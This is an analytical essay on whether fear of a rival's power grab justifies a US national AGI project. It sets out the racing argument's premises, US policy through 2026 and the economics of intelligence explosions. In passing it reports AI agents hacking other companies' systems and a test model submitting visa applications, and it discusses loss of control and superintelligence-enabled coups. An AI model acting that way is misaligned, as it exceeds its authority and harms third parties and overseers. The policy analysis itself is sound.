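# Fear of a rival's power grab as a reason for a national AGI project

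## The argument, step by step, and the terms it uses

The racing argument is the claim that a state must build superhuman artificial intelligence before its rival does, because whoever gets there first could dominate everyone else. Many of its defenders conclude that the government should lead the work, and compare it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs. The argument's defenders are mostly American, and the rival they have in mind is mostly China. According to Mateusz, who analysed the argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, two 2024 essays did the most to spread it, one by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

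The racing argument is about a single AI system that would settle the contest between the US and China, and it is easy to confuse with a milder position. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) described the dominant view in US politics at the time as a wish to preserve a general technological advantage over China. A politician can want that, and vote for chip factories and faster military adoption of AI, without believing that one system will settle the contest.

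### AGI, superintelligence and the decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, sometimes called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman at only one task.

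People who call for a race often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, yet the fear of domination fits superintelligence better. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state with AGI might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, in which case the advantage would not depend on building AGI first. Superintelligence is the clearest case in which being first could be decisive.

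The usual route from one to the other is an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Mateusz calls the mechanism by its other common name, recursive self-improvement. AI systems become good enough at AI research to replace people as its main driver, then build a more capable successor, which builds a still more capable one. Developers can also run many copies of these systems, each thinking much faster than a human researcher, so every gain in ability goes straight back into research. The idea is no longer confined to specialists. Late in 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in a social media post that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

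Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few months might be enough to win in an intelligence explosion, because those months could be the difference between AI of roughly human level and AI that is substantially superhuman. If AI improves gradually instead, a country that is six months behind has a somewhat worse product and time to catch up.

The standard term for a large enough lead is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014. In *Superintelligence*, he used it to mean a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two clarifications. First, the advantage is relative to what everyone else has at the time, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing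 now. Second, domination can be much harder than destruction. A nuclear power can destroy a rival's cities and still be unable to give that rival orders, because the rival can strike back. Katzke and Futerman, who use the term "decisive military advantage", therefore require that superintelligence could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz treats all of these as names for Bostrom's idea.

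### Two kinds of power grab

A power grab means taking control that others cannot check. People in this debate use the phrase both when one state takes such control over other states and when a few people take such control over their fellow citizens.

Superintelligence could be used to seize power both abroad and at home. Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarians could use it for world conquest and for total control of their own countries, with robotic soldiers and police who obey one leader perfectly, so that the leader need no longer fear a coup or a popular rebellion. Katzke and Futerman apply the same concern to the United States. They argue that if superintelligence gives its holder a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it also gives the small group that controls it (a company, a project leader, or some part of the national security establishment) a decisive advantage over the rest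 of the country, which makes a successful coup far more likely.

Either kind of power grab can still happen without the other. A government could dominate the world and keep holding elections at home, or a clique could seize a state and leave its neighbours alone. The argument for racing starts from fear that a rival will carry out the international kind. But a defender of the argument who wants to protect freedom as well as independence also needs a view on the domestic kind.

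### What a national project could look like

A national AGI project is an effort to build AGI or superintelligence that a government directs, funds or controls, whether or not companies do the work. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) places such arrangements on a continuum, with the formal seizure of a company only at the far end. They differ less in who owns the company than in who controls the models, including who holds them, who may use them, and who can release or withhold them.

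Subsidy and coordination are at the loose end of the range of national projects. The government helps the leading AI companies to get chips, electricity and building permits, and in return it may ask for information and an early look at new models. The companies still decide what to build and whom to sell it to.

Defence-style contracts, modelled on those with arms manufacturers, bind the state and the labs more tightly. The labs remain in private hands, but their staff need security clearances, some of their work is classified, they must report to the state, and the state gets priority in a crisis. The Cairo Review calls this the most likely outcome in the United States because it fits the American system better than outright ownership does.

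A forced merger goes further, because the government compels the leading labs to pool their researchers, chips and models in one project, a step known as centralisation. This ends the competition between the labs, but it need not transfer any property to the state, since investors might keep their stakes.

Full state ownership is the tightest form of control. The government buys or seizes the labs and is responsible for everything they do. The Manhattan Project comes close to this. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) recounts that the US government initiated and oversaw the whole project, and afterwards controlled nuclear technology within the country. In a variant that some people borrow from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the war, the government would own the AI infrastructure and private firms would operate it. Redwood Research's *Frontier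 AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that nationalisation would require the approval of Congress, whereas an American administration can change export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without it.

A country can move gradually from one form of national project to another. The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will first demand to see what the labs are doing, then require its permission for some training runs and releases, and then draw the labs into classified and military work. The government will seriously consider seizing the labs only if those steps fall short, or after a crisis.

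Slogans are a poor guide to which form someone has in mind. The White House has likened its AI initiative, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The historian Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project"), objects that the main actors in AI today are businessmen, not scientists, soldiers or officials.

### The six premises

Advocates rarely set the racing argument out in full. Mateusz finds four separate theses inside it: that AI capable of giving a superpower world domination is possible at all, that American domination would be a good thing, that the United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying is its best bet even after rivals react. People usually debate only the last, he observes, and treat the others as background. Katzke and Futerman trace the race to two assumptions, one about the military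 advantage and one about states that understand it and act rationally to survive. To get all the way to a government project, the argument needs a few more joints:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest.
2. The rival is trying to be first and might succeed.
3. The state cannot rely on mutual restraint.
4. Racing makes the rival's dominance less likely.
5. The state's own lead would not endanger freedom.
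6. A government-led project is the best way to win.

Therefore the state should start a national project to build superintelligence.

In his essay, Aschenbrenner defends most of these steps. On the second, he thinks the United States should assume it will face an all-out Chinese effort, though he does not claim to know Beijing's plans. He thinks China could succeed by building more power plants and data centres than America can and stealing the algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. On the third, he argues that a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and race for the decisive advantage, and each would fear that the other was about to. His case for the fourth includes safety, since a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems are under control, while a two-month lead would be too short for that. For the fifth, he puts his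 hope in "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution and in a society that lets different values flourish.

A defender can support the sixth premise, which is about means, with two of the problems Aschenbrenner raises: keeping foreign spies out of the labs, and finding perhaps 100 gigawatts of electricity for the largest cluster of chips. Governments have long experience of guarding secrets and mobilising industry.

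The feared outcome doesn't have to be likely for the argument to work, as long as it is bad enough. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders on the brink of superintelligence who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. These leaders consider Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. A government that puts its own survival first will go ahead, since 10 is less than 20. But the comparison leaves out the chance that China builds superintelligence first anyway, perhaps because the American project prompted it to try, and the chance that the people who control the American project abuse what they have built. The argument includes premises 4 and 5 to keep those two risks small.

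### What happens when one premise goes

The conclusion follows only if all six premises are at least likely to be true. If the first is false and superintelligence brings no dominance, falling behind is a familiar kind of setback that ordinary defence spending could handle. Aschenbrenner contrasts superintelligence with technologies such as stealth and hypersonic missiles. He writes that a lead in these is highly desirable, but that a country trailing in one or two of them can make up for it elsewhere.

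If the rival is not trying to build superintelligence, or has no chance of succeeding, fear of the rival gives the state no reason to hurry. The state might still want superintelligence for the medicines or profits it could produce.

If instead the danger is real but each side can hold back and check that the other is doing the same, an agreement would remove the threat of the rival's dominance without either side having to win. Katzke and Futerman recommend this course.

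The fourth premise fails if racing backfires. Mateusz argues that a bet that looks good when a country considers only its own actions can become a losing one after others respond, for instance with a matching project or a pre-emptive strike. A project that left the rival's dominance at least as likely as before would defeat its own purpose.

Without the fifth step, the state avoids domination by a foreign power but falls under domination at home. Some people might prefer that, but they would need a different argument, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue for democracy against authoritarian rule.

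A senator could accept the first five premises and still reject the sixth. She might believe that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, that China is pursuing it, that no treaty would hold, that speed helps, and that American institutions would survive victory, yet vote against a national project because she expects officials to slow the work down. In an opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop, a technology and security site, the author makes a similar argument, that putting AI infrastructure under government ownership, on the model of the Atomic Energy Commission, would repeat mistakes that stifled innovation in the past. The senator wants the United States to race, but through private companies. She might well agree to subsidies or a defence contract but oppose a merger. How much the sixth premise has to prove therefore depends on the form of project proposed, and a good argument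 for cheap electricity is not enough to justify a state monopoly.

One can also reject the racing argument and still want the state to own the labs. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, complain that both companies first promised to serve humanity but ended up protecting the value of their investors' shares. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving so dangerous a technology "in the hands of oligarchs". Both arguments are about who holds power over AI at home, so they would apply even if China had no AI programme.

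## Who has made the argument, and what the United States has done about it

The racing argument reached a wide public between June and November 2024, through two essays and one official recommendation. The people behind all three want the United States to have advanced AI before authoritarian rivals do, but only those behind two of them expect the government to lead the work.

### The statements of 2024

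Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the fullest case, and he alone describes what a national project would be like. He predicts "some form of government AGI project", which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. His reason is a blunt version of the sixth premise, that no start-up can handle superintelligence. He finds it absurd that Washington would leave such a technology to a young company in San Francisco, and compares it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thinks the government need not own the labs. Its relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud-computing companies. He expects the decisive work to happen in a SCIF, a secure room for handling classified material.

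He does not always make clear whether he is forecasting this project or recommending it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that he does both. A forecast and a recommendation need different support, since a government may well take over a technology without being the best body to run it. He also profits if investors come to share his view of where AI is going, because he founded an investment firm focused on AGI after leaving OpenAI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile, 2024).

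He wants the race to end in a deal with China, offered once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear order, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power and they agreed not to build bombs. His doubts about mutual restraint (the third premise) therefore apply to the period before anyone has won.

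Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of it is about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries, and it discusses rivals only in a short section on peace and government. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and describes it as a "country of geniuses", a phrase that TIME repeats in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Amodei sees no reason to expect that AI will favour democracy by itself, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would then use its military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer them a share in AI's benefits. More and more countries would join, until the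 remaining opponents were better off joining than competing.

This commits Amodei to most of what Aschenbrenner believes about the rival: that the leader in AI could set terms for everyone else, that autocracies might become that leader, and that moving fast makes an autocracy's lead less likely. He differs from Aschenbrenner on the sixth premise, because his plan has governments control exports and manage alliances but does not require them to take over companies like his own. He has since put more weight on the dangers of speed, and in a September 2026 essay he asked the industry to coordinate on a slower pace.

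In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The proposal was closer to defence contracting than to the Manhattan Project. The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the goods the project would need, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

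In its recommendation, the Commission states the sixth premise and assumes most of the others. The recommendation includes no argument that an agreement with China would fail, and no safeguard against misuse of the programme at home. The Commission also blurs the goal by describing AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

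A year after Aschenbrenner's essay, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which reports twelve months of research, examined how such a programme might work. It puts most weight on spying, arguing that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab and that anything the labs discover may soon be in Beijing. The claim supports the second premise, that the rival might succeed, because a country that can steal the leader's work needs no breakthroughs of its own. It gives less support to the sixth, because governments can impose security rules on a private company, as they do on makers of fighter jets, and leave the company to build the product. The paper cites the Commission and Aschenbrenner as evidence that calls for state involvement are growing.

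### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration took up the language of the race in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, July 2025). The plan opens with a statement by Donald Trump that "global competitors" are racing to exploit new technologies and that national security requires the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

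Aschenbrenner could have written that sentence, but the plan's reasoning differs from his. The plan says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" (chips, data centres, software and paying customers) will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military benefits from doing so. A country can have the largest ecosystem without building AGI first, and it can lose the lead and win it back. Katzke and Futerman found this milder aim, a general technological advantage over China, in American politics in 2024.

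The plan's measures match that aim. It contains more than 90 federal actions, including cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories, selling packages of American AI to allies, and enforcing export controls on chips more strictly. None sets a target of building AGI. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, the plan applies mainly to the government and not to the private sector, which includes the AI labs.

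Trump came closer to a government project on 24 November 2025, when he signed the order launching the Genesis Mission. The order, whose text appears in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens with the statement that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI.

The Department of Energy's assignment is much more modest. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that the department must identify federal computers that could serve the mission, including the supercomputers at the national laboratories and cloud services for training AI. It has 120 days to catalogue datasets that researchers could use with AI, and it must set common standards so that scientists can tell where a dataset came from and combine it with others. The administration expects national security to benefit through better materials, semiconductors,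 quantum devices and energy technology.

The department will also train models on this platform, but these are scientific models for jobs such as designing a new alloy or running a series of experiments. The order does not direct the department to build AGI. It also provides no budget. A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. For comparison, Aschenbrenner estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output at their peak. The New Atlantis puts that at about $100 billion a year today.

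Private companies were already spending on that scale without a national project. The same magazine estimates that about $100 billion a year was going into Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI, and considers it a step towards the project that Aschenbrenner wants. TIME reported in August 2025 that five companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) were together spending the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year, adjusted for inflation, on data centres. As a share of the economy, which is the measure Aschenbrenner uses, hundreds of billions of dollars is only a few times the Manhattan Project's peak year, but the companies were still outspending the wartime government.

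### Super Intelligence, in capital letters

By 2026 the administration was openly relying on private companies. In the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributes America's lead to the talent of its AI industry and to his refusal to burden that industry with regulation. He also kept describing AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote two of his statements from September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a boast that the United States is "leading China, and all others".

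On 29 September Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

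The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

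All four layers deal with the companies' own models, not with a foreign power. The accord gives the government no role in building AI and no access to the labs' work. If the government had mainly feared foreign theft, it would have asked for guarded buildings and security clearances.

The accord's name is easily misunderstood. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. The order, which Hindustan Times prints in full in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that artificial intelligence already had in federal law, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. Hindustan Times attributes the change to public hostility, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI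 and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. When American officials promise to lead the world in Super Intelligence, they are therefore talking about AI in general, and their promise is not evidence of a programme to build a system far more capable than any human.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, he assigned it to coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super ...". It is also supposed to handle the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

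Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). Other members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (Hindustan Times), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

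Clayton came close to making the racing argument when he explained the Force's purpose to the Journal. "The risk of not being first is high," he said. Coming second would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", while coming first would put the United States in a better position to deal with them. This is a version of the fourth premise, that racing reduces the danger from a rival. But he did not go as far as the first premise. A country can face more risk from its adversaries without being dominated by them, and officials could have made the same remark about hypersonic missiles.

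His plans for the Force are also far from Aschenbrenner's. Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and officials told the Journal that the Force would leave managing risk mainly to the companies. Under its charter, the Force reviews the dangers of AI and how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommends how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the Force will not be an AI research laboratory, and that Clayton, a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, is not an AI researcher.

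The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. That period began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is therefore due by 12 February 2027, though the administration can extend the work or hand it to a permanent agency. At the meeting, the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control over the models. They discussed no new laws or rules.

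They have been firmer about getting information. That week, Stan reports, the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, half-hearted fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Without a law requiring them, these warnings depend on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

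The Justice Department established its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its tasks include coordinating prosecutions that involve AI and protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. Of all these measures, the task force comes closest to Aschenbrenner's demand that the government keep Chinese spies out of the labs. But prosecutors mostly act after a theft, and a stolen model can be copied and used long before a trial.

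### The midterm elections

The Justice Department made its announcement two days after the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. An early count in Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* gave them at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, with 27 races still open. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the Force will deliver its report to a legislature that the president's party does not control.

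A national project on the scale that the Commission proposed would need money from Congress, which now means Democratic votes. Trump can still change export controls or issue orders to federal agencies by himself. Novak expects the new majorities to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) makes the same prediction and adds that the companies still want government contracts. Both writers are openly hostile to Trump, and both are guessing. Even if they are right, an inquiry into how companies won favours would be little evidence of how Democrats would vote on a national AGI project, which a bipartisan Commission recommended in 2024.

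### Selling chips to the rival

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to deny China advanced chips, because the most capable models need enormous numbers of them. Aschenbrenner called the American export controls "incredibly prescient". The Trump administration has loosened them. In July 2025, the month of the Action Plan, it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. On 8 December, two weeks after launching the Genesis Mission, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would judge applications to export such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

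Selling China chips, the scarcest input to superintelligence, for a share of the revenue is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. The sales make more sense as part of a competition over whose chips and software developers use. Supporters of the sales, including Huang, argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and that a ban would give the Chinese market to Nvidia's competitor Huawei. Lobbying by the chip industry may also have played a part.

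Other policies fit a race to superintelligence just as badly. The Action Plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including Chinese labs and the Chinese army. In September 2026 the administration also agreed to talks with Beijing about AI.

### Is any of this a national AGI project?

| Date | Who | What they say of the rival | What they ask for | What the government funded or ordered |
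|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | China could catch up by building faster and stealing algorithms | Secure labs and a government project by 2027 or 2028 | Nothing; a private essay |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Autocracies could use AI for repression and military power | A coalition of democracies with a clear lead; no chips for adversaries | Nothing; a private essay |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission | The United States is racing China to AGI | A "Manhattan Project-like program" with contracts over several years | Nothing; advice to Congress |
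| July 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | "Global competitors" are racing to exploit AI | Technological dominance through the largest ecosystem | More than 90 actions by federal agencies |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump, Genesis Mission | America is in a race for technology dominance | Faster scientific discovery with AI | An Energy Department platform for data, computing and scientific models; no money in the order |
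| 8 December 2025 | Trump, H200 decision | China is a customer | A 25 per cent share of the proceeds | Permission for sales to approved Chinese buyers |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies, the Accord | None of the four commitments concerns a rival | Internal controls and outside audits | Nothing that a court can enforce |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump, Super Intelligence Force | Clayton: not being first increases risks from adversaries | Continued American leadership | Coordination, incident reporting and a report within 120 days |

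None of the government's measures is a national AGI project, because none aims to build AGI or superintelligence. The Genesis Mission is organised like a national project, since a federal department runs it, but its purpose is to speed up science. The Force does not build anything, though Clayton's stated purpose for it is closer to the racing argument.

The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened. Aschenbrenner's date for the project is 2027 or 2028, so he may still be right.

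The loosest kind of national project requires very little, and arguably the United States already has some of it in the Action Plan's faster permits and Michael's reporting system. It lacks the common goal, because no law or order commits the government or the companies to building AGI, and the companies would be trying to build it even without Washington's help. Still, the Cairo Review expects nationalisation to begin with officials demanding to see what the labs are doing, and the Force has made that demand.

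For now, the administration's position resembles that of the imaginary senator who wants to win the race but leave the work to private companies. Unlike her, the administration probably doesn't believe that superintelligence will decide the balance of power, given what it has been willing to sell to China.

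## Would the first state to build superintelligence dominate the others?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of the argument for racing and look for consequences that its defenders would not want, an approach they call an internal critique. They do not try to predict whether superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else. They conclude that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also give rivals a reason to attack the project, make losing control of the technology more disastrous, and concentrate power at home.

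This method does not test the assumption of dominance, but Katzke and Futerman say what it requires. AI capability must jump suddenly rather than grow gradually, and the jump must break nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power can no longer retaliate. If capability grows gradually, other states can see where the leading project is heading in time to copy it, steal from it or attack it, and know-how will spread across borders anyway. If capability jumps but deterrence holds, the leader cannot safely use its army, however strong, against another nuclear power.

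### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could decide the contest depends on how much the leader can do in those months. Suppose two countries improve their AI at the same pace and one is four months ahead. The leader then automates AI research, and its pace rises tenfold. The follower needs four months to reach the point where the leader automated its research. In that time, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at its old pace.

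If the follower now automates its own research and also speeds up tenfold, the gap stays at 40 months' worth of progress, and the follower still reaches every level four months after the leader. But if the leader has meanwhile moved to a hundredfold pace, the gap widens again. A follower on the same path, four months behind, always trails by whatever the leader achieved in the last four months, so the gap keeps growing only if progress keeps accelerating.

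The table shows the gap eight months after the leader automates its research, under different assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Neither country speeds up | 4 |
| Both speed up tenfold, the follower four months later | 40 |
| As above, but the leader moves to a hundredfold pace after four months | 400 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, but the follower steals each model when it is one month old | 10 |
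| Both automate research four months apart, but AI speeds up only half of the work | 7 |

Theft shrinks the gap between the leading state and a follower because the follower no longer has to make the discoveries itself, although stolen models are of limited use to a country without enough chips to run them. Bottlenecks in research shrink the gap even more. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that AI cannot speed up, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only double the project's pace.

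*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country four months behind needs about 1.4 times as much computing power to match the leader, and it might make up the difference by buying more chips. A country 40 months behind needs about 39 times as much, which no one can buy quickly.

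### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, study when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

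The threshold is based on how much each one-point gain must raise research effort for the next to come as quickly. On past trends, 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, and a one-point gain takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. If a one-point gain raises research effort by less than 15 per cent, the next point takes longer.

To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's own engineers, published with a third model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Each point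 therefore produces only about 0.6 of the next, so progress would slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

Even 9 per cent may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate and engineers' labour is only one part of research. But 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the figure for the latest models may be higher. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

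The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold in their formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the same 9 per cent would exceed. Research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. Their calculation is therefore weak evidence that an intelligence explosion has not begun, and weaker evidence about whether one will begin next year. In August 2025, before most of these gains, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and algorithms together) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave an 8 per cent chance.

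A shortage of chips could slow AI research even if very capable AIs were doing it. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Automated researchers would produce many more ideas without adding chips to test them on. Some improvements to algorithms also work only at very large scale, so a new design may be useless until its owner has enough chips to train it at that scale. Both bottlenecks favour the country with the most chips, which may not be the country that automates research first.

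Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer immediately, such as programming, mathematics and making other AI systems run more efficiently. These skills feed back into AI research. A country could then be years ahead in designing algorithms but barely ahead in building ships or planning a military campaign. Narrow gains might spill over into other fields, for instance if AI discovered a way to learn new tasks from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if acceleration became self-sustaining, small differences in skill between AI developers could turn into large differences in power.

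### Having the technology and using it

A state with broad superintelligence would still have to put it to use in factories, power grids and armies before it could win a war with it. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how armies adopted electricity, because they regard both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which find uses in almost every part of an economy and keep improving as other technologies adapt to them. They argue that such a technology adds to military power by spreading through industry and the armed forces, and that this takes decades. Engineers had a working dynamo by 1866 and a transformer by 1886, but the military benefits came later, in communications, transport, fortifications, weapon controls and factory productivity.

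Russia is their most telling example. Its forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for the country to exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia kept pace in submarines, a much narrower technology, which helps rule out the explanation that its military was simply bad at adopting new technology.

If AI follows the same pattern, being first to build the best model matters less than having the engineers, factories and electricity to use it widely. Ding and Dafoe argue that a strong army backed by strong industry can increase its lead, and they criticise scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and level the balance of power. A country can therefore gain a lasting military advantage from AI without building superintelligence first, and building it first does not guarantee one.

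Firms have been slow to benefit from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But the survey is weak evidence about superintelligence. People had to redesign factories to make use of the electric motor, whereas a superintelligence could do much of the redesigning itself and might also run the robots that build the new factory.

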